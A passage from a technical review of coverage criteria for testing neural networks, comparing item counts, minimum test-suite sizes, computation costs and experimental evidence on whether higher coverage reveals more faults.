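is a polynomial of degree t in n. For a fixed t, the number of items therefore grows polynomially with the width of the layer. Doubling the width squares the number of conceivable patterns.

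The number grows much faster with t. Going from t to t + 1 multiplies it by 2(n − t)/(t + 1). For a layer of 78 neurons, this factor is about 51 from pairs to triples and about 38 from triples to groups of four. The factor falls as t increases, but the number of settings per group still doubles with each step. At t = n the only group is the whole layer, and its 2^n settings are the layer's activation patterns, so t-way coverage ranges from single neurons to whole-layer patterns.

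In large networks, even small values of t produce many items to cover. VGG-16, an ImageNet network, has two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons each. There are 16.8 million SS pairs between them, and each layer has 33.5 million pair settings and about 92 billion three-way settings.

### How few tests could be enough

Covering many items does not necessarily require many tests, because one test covers many items at once. In pairwise coverage, each test covers a quarter of them.

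The smallest possible suite is easiest to calculate if the tester can set every sign freely. For pairwise coverage, the problem is then the same as for on-off switches, where ten tests are enough for up to 126 of them. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives the general result, which Kleitman and Spencer proved in one paper and Katona in another. The largest number of switches for which N tests can cover all pairs is

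C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011) state the same result in a slightly different form and add that Rényi had already solved the case of even N.

Nine tests are enough for up to 56 neurons and ten for up to 126, so a layer of 78 neurons needs ten. Fifteen tests are enough for up to 3,003 neurons and sixteen for up to 6,435, so a layer of 4,096 needs sixteen. A layer of a million would need 24. Layers can share the same tests, because each test sets the signs in all of them. Ten tests could therefore cover all 34,412 pair settings of the network with 260 neurons.

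The number of tests grows so slowly because each additional test doubles the number of on-off records a neuron can have over the suite. If two neurons had the same record, no test would have one on and the other off, so every neuron needs its own. N tests allow at most 2^N records, so 4,096 neurons need at least 12 tests. The exact minimum is 16 because each pair of neurons also needs a test with both on and another with both off.

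Larger groups need more tests, but still few compared with the number of items. Ten switches have 960 three-way settings, and Kuhn and colleagues cover them all with 13 tests. No suite could cover them with fewer than eight, since each test produces only one of the eight settings for each group of three. For groups of t among n switches, Kuhn and colleagues put the number of tests roughly in proportion to 2^t · log n. Later tests cover fewer new settings. With 30 switches, 18 tests cover about 95% of the three-way settings, but covering all of them takes 33.

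SS coverage has fewer items than pairwise coverage but needs more tests. For a layer of n condition neurons, full SS coverage takes at least n + 1 tests, even if the tester can set all signs freely. In the proof, the layer's possible patterns are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins two patterns that differ in exactly one sign. For three neurons, this is an ordinary cube with eight corners.

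1. For each neuron in the layer, full SS coverage requires two tests between which only that neuron changes sign. These tests lie at the two ends of an edge. Choose one such edge for each neuron, which gives n edges.
2. The chosen edges cannot form a closed loop. A walk around a loop returns to the pattern where it began, so it must change each sign an even number of times. But only one of the chosen edges changes any given sign.
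3. A set of n edges without a loop has at least n + 1 corners, because each connected piece has one more corner than it has edges.
4. Every one of these corners is the pattern of some test, so the suite contains at least n + 1 tests.

By the same argument, MC/DC in its simplest form needs at least n + 1 tests. For two adjacent layers, n + 1 tests are also enough if the signs can be chosen freely. In the first test, every condition neuron is off and every decision neuron is on. In each of the other n tests, exactly one condition neuron is on, a different one each time, and every decision neuron is off. Between the first test and any other, therefore, one condition neuron and all the decision neurons change sign.

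In the network with 260 neurons, the widest layer of condition neurons has 78, so SS coverage needs at least 79 tests. Separate suites for the three pairs of adjacent layers would take 79 + 63 + 74 = 216 tests, so the minimum is between 79 and 216 if the signs can be chosen freely. Pairwise coverage needs only ten tests, although it has almost three times as many items. For a layer of 4,096 condition neurons, SS coverage needs at least 4,097 tests, compared with 16 for pairwise coverage.

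Real networks do not let the tester set signs freely. The small network shows how much this changes the minimum, with the origin excluded and infeasible items left out of the last column:

| Criterion | Items | Fewest tests, free signs | Fewest tests, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairwise coverage, both layers | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| SS coverage | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Patterns of the whole network | 64 | 64 | 12 |

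Dependencies between neurons raise the first three minimums because the patterns that cover items most efficiently are not available. They lower the last minimum because most of the 64 patterns are infeasible.

The eight inputs (1, 0.5), (1, 3), (−1, 1), (−20, −1), (−1, −0.5), (0, −1), (1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) cover all nine SS pairs. Four tests are too few because a change in one condition neuron often affects only some of the decision neurons. For example, when c₁ changes sign while c₂ is on and c₃ is off, d₁ and d₃ can change sign but d₂ stays on. Covering (c₁, d₂) requires two more tests, with c₂ off and c₃ on.

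The minimums for free signs therefore poorly predict how many tests a real network will need. They do show that one cannot infer the number of tests from the number of items, because a criterion with more items can need fewer tests if each test exercises a large share of them.

### Time and memory

The amount of computation needed to calculate a coverage score is distinct from both the number of items and the number of tests. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared the computation needed for about a dozen criteria before testing some of them on language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They wanted criteria whose computation grows only polynomially, since faster growth would be impractical on models of that size.

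The table shows their formulas applied to 10,000 tests on the network with 260 neurons. It leaves out the computation needed to run the network itself, which is the same for every criterion. In the formulas, s is the number of tests, m is the number of neurons in the network, n is the number in one layer, and "sum" means the sum over all layers. NLC is the layer-wise measure that uses the covariances between neurons, and the table includes only the largest term of the computation it requires.

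| Criterion | Formula for the number of steps | Steps | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | s · m | 2.6 million | polynomial |
| NLC | s · sum of n(n + 1)/2 | 89 million | polynomial |
| Pairwise coverage | s · 2 · sum of C(n, 2) | 172 million | exponential |
| Three-way coverage | s · 3 · sum of C(n, 3) | 5.8 billion | exponential |
| SS coverage | s(s − 1) · m² | 6.8 trillion | polynomial |

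Ren and colleagues left t-way coverage out of their experiments because they classed it as exponential. They also left out SS coverage because, although polynomial, it takes more computation than most other criteria. But by their formulas, pairwise coverage takes about twice as many steps as NLC, which they kept, and SS coverage takes about 39,000 times as many as pairwise coverage.

For a fixed t, both the number of items in t-way coverage and the effort it takes grow polynomially with the width of the layers. The effort grows exponentially with t, but the tester chooses t and can keep it at 2, so the label "exponential" is misleading. Wide layers make three-way coverage impractical, but they don't rule out pairwise coverage.

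Ren and colleagues' formula also overestimates memory. It multiplies the number of t-way settings by the number of tests, but the program needs only one bit per setting to record whether it has occurred, regardless of the number of tests. All pair settings of the network with 260 neurons then fit in about 4 kilobytes. A layer of 4,096 neurons needs about 4 megabytes for pairs and about 11 gigabytes for three-way settings.

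For SS coverage, the factor m² is too large. Ren and colleagues reason that, for each pair of tests, the program must compare the signs of all m neurons and then check whether only one neuron in a layer has changed. The program performs these operations one after the other, so the steps add up to a multiple of m. Ren and colleagues also count each pair of tests twice. Correcting both errors reduces the figure in the table from 6.8 trillion steps to about 13 billion.

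Instead of comparing every two tests, the program can group the tests by their pattern in the condition layer and record for each group which decision neurons have been on and which have been off. For each pattern, the program then looks up the n patterns that differ from it in one sign. An SS pair is covered if its decision neuron has been on in one group and off in the other. The number of look-ups grows in proportion to the number of tests, not to its square, so the computation needed for the score is not a strong reason to exclude SS coverage either.

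Ren and colleagues also left out path-driven coverage. Its items are the on-off settings of paths, each of which takes one neuron from each of k consecutive layers. For k = 2, the network with 260 neurons has 12,793 paths, as many as it has SS pairs, and each path has four settings. For k = 3, it has 565,750 paths and 4.5 million settings. As with t-way coverage, the number of items grows exponentially with k but polynomially with the width for a fixed k. The formula in the analysis's text is correct, but the product in its summary table starts at the first layer of the network instead of the first layer of the path, which would give almost 17 million paths for k = 2.

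Sign-based criteria have a further problem with language models. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of attention blocks as neurons, and these blocks combine information from different words using exponentials and products. Fixing the signs of their outputs does not make the model affine, so a pattern no longer corresponds to one simple formula.

Finding the tests usually takes far longer than scoring them, and the time depends directly on the number of items. Sun and colleagues' solver targets one item at a time. At one second per attempt, which is about what it took on some of their networks, one attempt per item on the 260-neuron network would take 3.6 hours for SS coverage, 9.6 hours for pairwise coverage and almost 18 days for three-way coverage. The tester can skip any item that an earlier test happened to exercise. But no test can exercise an infeasible item, so the solver makes at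 least one failed attempt on each of these.

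## Ways to reduce the number of items

The simplest way to reduce the number of items is to leave out the neuron pairs that probably matter least. A tester can also group neurons, keep only those that most affect the label, or replace the list of items with a statistic. All of these methods lose some information about how neurons behave together.

### Keeping the largest weights

Sun and colleagues tried a version of sign-sign (SS) coverage that keeps only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights in absolute value for each decision neuron, reasoning that a larger weight usually means more influence. The number of items is then ten times the number of decision neurons, so doubling the width of every layer only doubles it. In the network with 260 neurons, this reduces the number of pairs from 12,793 to 1,820. At one second per attempt, the solver would need half an hour instead of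 3.6 hours. In VGG-16, it leaves 40,960 of the 16.8 million pairs between the two layers of 4,096 neurons.

On the ten MNIST networks, the shorter list of pairs with large weights gave about the same coverage and share of adversarial examples as the full list. Sun and colleagues suggest using the shorter list as a quick first pass or even as a substitute for the full one. But a random selection of pairs would probably also give about the same share of adversarial examples as the full list, so the result does not show that pairs with large weights are more useful. If a seventh of the tests contain the same share of adversarial examples, the tester also finds only about a seventh as many.

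Selecting pairs by weight ignores the neurons' outputs, which affect their influence as much as the weights do. It can also drop a condition neuron. In the small network, keeping only the largest weight into each decision neuron leaves the pairs (c₂, d₁), (c₂, d₂) and (c₃, d₃), none of which contains c₁. A tester could therefore get a full score without ever testing the effect of c₁.

### Grouping neurons

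Sun and colleagues also define SS coverage for sets of neurons, which they call features. A pair of features is covered when every neuron in both changes sign between two tests, while all other neurons in the earlier layer keep their signs. Splitting each layer of the 260-neuron network into groups of up to ten gives layers of 8, 7, 8 and 5 groups, which form only 152 pairs. Groups of g neurons reduce the number of pairs by a factor of about g².

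Grouping neurons hides their individual effects. In the small network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) give 0% SS coverage because c₁, c₂ and c₃ all change sign together. If the tester treats these three neurons as one feature, the same two tests cover two of the three remaining pairs, because d₁ and d₂ also change sign. The score rises to 67%, although the tests still don't show which of the three neurons caused the changes in d₁ and d₂.

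Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 feature pairs at random on VGG-16. Each condition feature was an arbitrary set of neurons containing at most 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of its layer. The resulting test suites contained 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% adversarial examples respectively. Smaller features led to adversarial examples closer to the original images. Each adversarial example differed from its original in about half of the pixels, but only slightly.

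The reduction in items here came from sampling, since arbitrary sets of neurons can overlap and far outnumber the neurons themselves. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 12 trillion sets of four. Grouping reduces the number of items only if the tester fixes a short list of groups in advance.

Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, offer a natural list. Many neurons in such a layer apply the same weights to different parts of the image, and together they form a feature map. Two layers with 64 maps of 1,024 neurons each have 4.3 billion neuron pairs but only 4,096 pairs of maps. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, used feature maps in their tool DNNCov to make SS coverage practical for larger networks. The standard test sets reached the following scores:

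| Network | Task | SS coverage | Neuron coverage, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | digits | 5.8% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | digits | 44.2% | 90.6% |
| LeNet-5 | digits | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 24.7% | 100% |
| TinyTaxiNet | position of a plane on a runway | 27.6% | 67.7% |

Usman and colleagues also built suites of 800 MNIST images each, with one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits, to make the comparison missing from the earlier experiment with the digit 0. SS coverage was 0% for every suite, so it could not distinguish suites with few digits from suites with many. Value-sign and value-value coverage, two of the SS variants, were highest for the suite with all ten digits.

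SS coverage was also 0% on suites of 1,000 images in which up to 10% of the images contained a small white square. A deliberately corrupted network had learned to label images with this square as 7. Coverage may have been zero in these cases because ordinary images rarely reverse one whole feature map while leaving all the others unchanged.

DNNCov recovers some of the lost detail by counting how many test pairs cover each item. When Usman and colleagues replaced 10% of a suite with adversarial examples, value-value coverage hardly changed, but the average count rose from about 35,200 to 44,300.

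### Selecting important neurons

Another approach is to measure how much each neuron contributes to the network's decisions. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, do this with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the output value for the chosen label and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It then repeats the step layer by layer until it reaches the input. If v_j is the output of neuron j and w_jk its weight to neuron k, its relevance is

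R_j = sum over k of R_k · (v_j · w_jk) / (sum over i of v_i · w_ik),

where i runs over all neurons in the layer of j. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

On the input (1, −0.4) in the small network, c₁ contributes 7.2 to the value of d₁, c₂ contributes −5.6 and c₃ contributes nothing, for a total of 1.6. If d₁ has relevance 1, then c₁ receives 7.2/1.6 = 4.5 and c₂ receives −5.6/1.6 = −3.5. The shares add up to 1, and the negative share means that c₂ lowered the value of d₁.

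The DeepImportance method adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the m highest-scoring neurons in one layer. It then groups each selected neuron's outputs into clusters of similar values, choosing the number of clusters automatically. A coverage item is a combination of one cluster from each selected neuron, and a test covers the combination closest to the outputs it produces in those neurons.

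With two clusters per neuron, m selected neurons give 2^m items, or 64 for six neurons and 4,096 for twelve. All 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5 would give 1.9 × 10^25. The method therefore resembles coverage of whole activation patterns, but it uses only a few neurons and records each neuron's cluster instead of its sign. It includes interactions of every size among the selected neurons, but none that involve other neurons.

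The number of items still grows exponentially with m, and each test covers exactly one. Twelve neurons with three clusters each have 531,441 combinations, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover at most 1.9% of them.

Gerasimou and colleagues checked their selection of important neurons by altering the pixels most relevant to each decision and measuring how far the neurons' outputs moved. On LeNet-5, the average distance was 4.18 for the important neurons and 0.93 for randomly chosen ones. For Dave-2, a network that steers a car, the figures were 2.83 and 1.16. These results support the selection only weakly, because the neurons rated most relevant tend to have large outputs, which have more room to change, and because the same method chose both the neurons and the pixels.

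Adding up relevance over the training data also gives a low total to a neuron that decides the label for only a few unusual images. The method may therefore exclude that neuron, even though the network is most likely to fail on those images.

### Following paths through the layers

DeepImportance selects the same neurons for all inputs and covers one layer at a time. *NPC* (Neuron Path Coverage; Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead selects neurons separately for each input and in every layer. In each layer, it takes the neurons with the largest positive relevance until their combined relevance exceeds a set fraction of the output value. The selected neurons form the input's critical decision path.

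Comparing each new test with the path of every training image would take a lot of computation. The method therefore sorts the paths for each label into k clusters and merges each cluster into one typical path, which keeps the neurons that appear in most of its members. A new test is compared, layer by layer, with the typical paths for the label that the network gives it. The similarity is

(number of neurons in both paths) / (number of neurons in at least one of them).

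The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal sections and counts each section as one item for each layer of each typical path. With n labels, k clusters per label and L layers, there are n · k · L · m items, however wide the layers are. For example, 10 labels, 4 clusters per label, 5 layers and 100 sections make 20,000 items.

A second version replaces this similarity with a distance. For each cluster, it finds the training image whose path is most similar to the new test's path, then measures the distance between the neurons' outputs on the two inputs. This version has the same number of items but still has to search the paths of individual training images.

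Neither version records which neurons differ from the typical path. Suppose the typical path contains neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some layer, and one test's path contains only 1 and 2 while another's contains only 3 and 4. Both tests have a similarity of 2/4, so they exercise the same item in the first version even though they share no neurons in that layer. Two tests that rely on different interactions can therefore count as duplicates.

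Xie and colleagues found that setting the outputs along the critical paths to zero changed the network's label in 98.9% of cases on average, so the selected neurons clearly matter for the label. But the researchers had chosen the method's settings partly by how often the label changed, and removing the strongest evidence for a label should often change it. The result does not show that the similarity sections divide the network's behaviour in a useful way.

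### Replacing combinations with covariances

Yuan and colleagues dropped the list of items altogether in Neural Coverage (NLC), which they presented in 2023. They wanted a measure that uses the neurons' exact outputs, takes account of correlations and needs no threshold. NLC is based on covariance, which is positive if two neurons tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For neurons i and j with outputs o_i and o_j, it is

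cov(i, j) = average of (o_i − average of o_i) · (o_j − average of o_j),

where each average is over the test suite. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output varies. For a layer of n neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1/n²) · sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)|,

and the total is the sum over all layers. The program needs to store only n(n + 1)/2 different values per layer, whatever the size of the suite.

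This formula loses information, as the earlier example of two suites with identical records for each neuron shows. Suppose both neurons output 1 when on and 0 when off.

| Tests | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (on, on), (off, off) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| (on, off), (off, on) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| all four | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 100% |

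The covariances of the first two suites differ only in sign, and NLC uses their absolute values, so it gives both suites the same score even though they share no combinations. Merging the two suites covers every on-off combination but halves the score, because the covariances cancel out.

### The 2026 review of NLC

Kim and colleagues first object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. In their example, a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite may be better.

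Yuan and colleagues proposed updating the score only when it rises and ignoring any test that would lower it. The result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the score stays at 100. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on three networks by shuffling the test images 20 times. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet.

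NLC also has no upper limit, so developers cannot use it to measure what share of a goal a suite has reached or to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues answered that developers should make it as large as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that this could help a tool that generates tests, but say it does not help a developer decide whether a suite is sufficient. They trace the problem to the decision to avoid thresholds, since dividing outputs into fixed sections gives coverage a maximum and ensures that it never falls. They leave open whether a continuous measure could avoid these faults, perhaps by using the volume that the outputs fill.

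Their next objection concerns the sum of covariances. They give two tables of covariances for three neurons:

- first: [4, 1, 0; 1, 4, 1; 0, 1, 4]
- second: [4, 0, 2; 0, 4, 0; 2, 0, 4]

In the first case, the middle neuron is correlated with each of the others. In the second, only the two outer neurons are correlated. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC is the same. The sum also counts each covariance twice but each variance only once.

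Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which reflects how much volume the outputs fill. It is 56 for the first table and 48 for the second. The suite with all four settings would score 0.0625, and the two smaller suites would both score 0 because the determinant squares the covariance. The determinant is also zero whenever one neuron has the same output on every test, however much the others vary. Kim and colleagues note that it takes more computation and does not solve NLC's basic problems.

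Adding up the layers also distorts the score. In the networks Kim and colleagues measured, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so changes in the other layers hardly affected it. Yuan and colleagues had set out to include all layers, though one could defend the imbalance on the grounds that later layers represent more meaningful features. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate score for each layer, but one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, which leaves no overall ranking.

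In their review, Kim and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test suites by assumed quality, placing 10,000 ordinary test images above suites made by adding noise to only 100 images, and then checked which criteria gave the same ranking. Kim and colleagues argue that variety depends on how it is measured, because images that look alike to a person can produce very different outputs inside a network.

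To support this, they compared how often different neuron outputs occurred in the full CIFAR-10 test set and in noisy copies of 100 images. The divergence from the full set, where zero would mean identical distributions, was 0.00006 for 100 random images and 0.00008 for images chosen from 100 different clusters, but 0.011 for images from a single cluster. However, a close match on this measure does not prove equal variety. All three suites in the table above have the same distribution of outputs, although the first two contain only half of the combinations.

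Yuan and colleagues also ranked suites of adversarial examples above the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues reply that finding faults is different from covering behaviour, because one test that exposes a fault usually covers less than a broad suite that exposes none.

Yuan and colleagues ranked a third kind of suite below the ordinary test set. It consisted of 1,000 images altered by adversarial methods, but not enough to change their labels. Kim and colleagues see value in such images because they lie close to the point where the label would change. Kim's group tested the ranking on 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary test set detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46. This contradicts the assumed order, but the difference is small. Kim's group also did not report the size of the altered suite, which matters because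 Yuan and colleagues based their ranking partly on the ordinary set being ten times as large.

Kim and colleagues say that a separate experiment, in which NLC guided test generation, was soundly designed. For future comparisons, they recommend using real or introduced faults and a series of test suites in which each suite contains the previous one, so that a larger suite can't be weaker than a smaller one.

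### Causal links between neurons

Two neurons can covary or change sign together without one affecting the other. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are always on together, and d depends only on c₂. Then d also rises and falls with c₁, even if the weight between c₁ and d is zero. Causal coverage, which Kim and colleagues mention among the existing criteria, uses statistical tests of independence to identify causal relations between neurons.

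In the example, such a test would have to compare cases where c₂ stays the same and c₁ varies. A suite in which the two neurons always change together contains no such cases, so the method needs varied data to separate their effects. Two adjacent layers have as many possible links as SS pairs, and the tester can drop links that have no effect in the data. But this may also remove links that matter only for rare inputs.

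### Combining properties of the input

A more radical approach is to ignore the network under test and cover combinations of input properties. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, propose Manifold Combination Coverage. A separate learned model, the encoder, compresses each image into d numbers, which ideally describe meaningful properties such as the slant of a digit. The method divides the range of each number into k sections that contain equal shares of the training data. Its coverage is

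(number of combinations of sections that the tests reach) / k^d.

With two numbers and ten sections each, there are 100 combinations. With ten numbers, there are ten billion.

Byun and colleagues point out that developers constantly retrain and redesign networks, which changes any score based on neurons. For instance, a single input gives almost 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 if the neurons use the sigmoid function, whose output is always positive. The same input scores much lower with a function whose output can be negative, even if both networks perform equally well. A suite's Manifold Combination Coverage stays the same as long as the tester keeps the same encoder. A second model, the decoder, can turn an uncovered combination into an image of what is missing, which is much easier to interpret than an uncovered pair of neurons.

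Byun and colleagues compared the criterion with several neuron-based criteria on nine networks. It produced more balanced test suites and found nearly as many failures, but the results for all criteria depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings.

Combinatorial testing can avoid this exponential growth. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) also compress the inputs with a learned model but, as Kim and colleagues describe it, apply combinatorial testing to the resulting properties. Ten properties with ten sections each form 45 pairs of properties, so covering only pairs leaves 45 · 100 = 4,500 items instead of ten billion. As with pairwise coverage of neurons, larger combinations are not covered. Some pairs may also be infeasible because no realistic image has both properties.

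### Fewer items can require more tests

The number of items is a poor predictor of the number of tests needed, as it is for the full criteria. The table gives lower limits on the number of tests for the 260-neuron network, assuming that the tester can produce any combination of values.

| Criterion | Items | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coverage | 34,412 | 10 |
| SS coverage, all pairs | 12,793 | 79 |
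| SS coverage, ten largest weights | 1,820 | 11 |
| SS coverage, groups of up to ten neurons | 152 | 9 |
| DeepImportance, ten neurons with two clusters each | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Neuron Path Coverage, settings as in the example above | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Manifold Combination Coverage, three numbers with ten sections each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last three criteria need the most tests because each test covers only one item in DeepImportance and Manifold Combination Coverage, and 20 in this example of Neuron Path Coverage.

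The original aim was to test interactions inside the network, and the clown that a network misclassifies as a car shows how much of that aim each method keeps. Suppose the neurons for noses and for the colour red are in the same layer, and the suite already contains an ordinary face and a red car. Pairwise coverage requires a test with both neurons on. DeepImportance requires one only if it has selected both neurons and its clusters separate on from off. SS coverage does not require one, with or without the shorter lists, and Neuron Path Coverage may count the clown as a duplicate of another image labelled "car". Manifold Combination Coverage requires an image like the clown only if the encoder represents noses and redness as separate properties.

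If the two neurons output 1 when on and 0 when off, the face and the car alone give an NLC score of 0.25, and adding the clown lowers it to 0.17. The clown is the only image that reveals the mistake, but it would not count under the rule that ignores any test that lowers the score.

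## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The case for each criterion so far rests on what a test suite must do to reach a high score. Whether suites with higher scores reveal more mistakes is a question for experiments. According to Guo and colleagues, work on coverage-guided testing assumes that tests are more likely to uncover errors if they explore more of a network's behaviour. The experiments on this assumption seem to contradict one another, largely because they test three different claims:

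- Fault detection: of two test suites, the one with higher coverage reveals more mistakes.
- Diversity: the suite with higher coverage contains more varied inputs.
- Guidance: a tool that generates tests finds more mistakes if it aims for items that no test has covered.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a thousand varied images are diverse but reveal no mistakes if the network labels them all correctly, while many mistakes can come from a thousand slightly different copies of one misclassified image, which are not diverse.

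### Which criteria the studies measured

Most of the evidence concerns single neurons. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured only neuron coverage. Ren and colleagues tested more criteria but left out sign-sign (SS) and t-way coverage because of the computation involved. Usman and colleagues measured SS coverage and its three variants, but for whole feature maps instead of single neurons. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calculated the same four scores for test suites of different sizes but did not count mistakes.

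| Study | Criteria | SS coverage | T-way coverage | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | neuron coverage | no | no | all three |
| Usman and colleagues | single-neuron criteria, SS and its variants | yes, on feature maps | no | fault detection, diversity |
| Li and colleagues | single-neuron criteria, SS and its variants | yes | no | none |
| Ren and colleagues | single-neuron criteria, NLC, causal coverage | no | no | all three |

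None of these four studies measured t-way coverage. Ma and colleagues measured it in their DeepCT experiments, but they did not run a comparison that targeted single neurons, so their results cannot show whether covering pairs helps.

### The first doubts

Two papers from 2019 questioned the link between coverage and mistakes: *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, by Zenan Li and colleagues, and *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, by Yizhen Dong and colleagues. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, by Shenao Yan and colleagues, followed in 2020. Ren and colleagues list all three among the studies critical of coverage criteria, which pointed out, for instance, that some criteria correlate too weakly with the quality of the network.

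Robustness and quality are properties of the network, not of the test suite. A weak correlation between coverage and these properties is a reason not to use coverage to judge the network, but it leaves open whether coverage can distinguish a good test suite from a poor one.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults. They took sets of 100 images, with every class equally represented, and altered them with two standard attack methods, which look for small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They gave each attack an extra term that raises neuron coverage, and varied the term's weight and other settings. This produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks, of which four read digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs and two steered a car. For each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold, they calculated the correlation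 between neuron coverage and the share of wrong answers.

Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. It would be easy to conclude that coverage does harm, but most of the negative correlations were weak. Counting everything below 0.3 as weak and everything above 0.7 as strong, as the researchers did, gives this picture:

| Strength | Number of results |
|---|---|
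| Strong | 3 (2 positive, 1 negative) |
| Moderate | 16 |
| Weak | 37 |
| Not calculated | 8 |

The correlation also varied between attacks. For one of the digit networks, at a threshold of 0.2, it was 0.76 with one attack and −0.16 with the other. Neuron coverage therefore had no consistent relation to the number of wrong answers in these suites.

The way the suites were built probably explains some of the negative correlations. Without the coverage term, the attack succeeded on 65% of images on average. Raising the term's weight to its maximum increased coverage but reduced the success rate to 35%, because the attack was optimizing for two objectives at once. Suites with higher coverage would therefore contain fewer failures even if coverage itself had no effect.

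The term also penalises uneven activity within a layer, which pushes all the neurons there towards the same output. A suite can gain neuron coverage this way while producing mostly one setting for each pair of neurons, with both on. The study therefore provides little evidence about suites with high pairwise coverage.

### Larger suites score higher

Many experiments on fault detection do not control for the size of the test suite. Researchers add adversarial examples to a suite and take the rise in coverage as evidence that the criterion responds to mistakes, but coverage can also rise because the suite is larger. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, nine studies added error-revealing inputs in this way, while five kept the size constant and varied only the share of such inputs.

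SS coverage is particularly sensitive to size because it compares tests with one another. A suite of 100 tests contains 4,950 pairs of tests, and a suite of 6,400 contains about 20 million. Li and colleagues measured the effect on three LeNet networks for MNIST:

| Network | Criterion | 100 images | 800 images | 6,400 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | SS | 1.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| LeNet-4 | SS | 14.4% | 28.2% | 35.7% |
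| LeNet-5 | SS | 1.9% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| LeNet-4 | value-value | 66.9% | 67.2% | 67.4% |

If LeNet-4 mislabels 10% of all images, about the error rate that Usman and colleagues report, a suite of 100 images reveals about 10 mistakes and a suite of 800 reveals about 80. SS coverage doubles from 14% to 28% between the two suites. A researcher who compared many suites of different sizes would therefore find a strong correlation between SS coverage and mistakes, but a tester could not use that correlation to choose between two suites of 800 images.

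These figures support the suspicion that the number of images explains part of the rise in SS coverage that Sun and colleagues saw as they added one digit after another. In the table, going from 800 to 6,400 images raised SS coverage by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, with no planned change in the kind of image. The networks differ too much to say how much of the rise the number of images explains.

### The same number of mistakes, different scores

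Usman and colleagues avoided the problem of size by making all the suites in a series the same size. One series varied the number of digits. The other two replaced up to 10% of the images, one with adversarial examples and the other with images containing the white square that the corrupted network labels as 7. The table shows how these changes affected some of the scores.

| Criterion | More digits | More adversarial examples | More white squares |
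|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | stays at 100% | no clear change | stays at 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | rises | rises | falls |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | rises | rises | rises |
| Boundary and strong activation | rises | rises | rises |
| SS | stays at 0% | rises | stays at 0% |
| Sign-value | stays at 0% | rises | falls |
| Value-sign | rises | rises | falls |
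| Value-value | rises | no clear change | stays at 100% |

The two series with mistakes contain almost the same number of them. At 10% replacement, the network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.5% with adversarial examples and from 98.5% to 89.6% with white squares. If mistakes themselves raised SS coverage, it should have risen in both series. It rose only with the adversarial examples, so something else about them must have raised it. One difference is that the attack altered pixels across the whole image, while the square covered only one corner.

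The white squares also show the difference between failures and faults. All the failures the square causes come from one fault, the backdoor that the manipulated training data left in the network. A suite with ten such images reveals the same fault as a suite with a hundred, so there is no reason for coverage to keep rising. Under a good criterion, coverage should still rise with the first few, because ordinary images don't trigger the backdoor. SS coverage did not rise, and neither did neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.

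This ambiguity also affects the negative findings. If a hundred adversarial examples exploit the same weakness, they add a hundred failures but may barely raise coverage. Coverage will then correlate weakly with failures even if it tracks the number of distinct faults quite well. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted failures, so their results do not rule out a link between coverage and distinct faults. To test for one, researchers would have to group failures by cause or insert known faults, as Kim's group did on a small scale with 101 mutants.

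### New inputs or wrong answers

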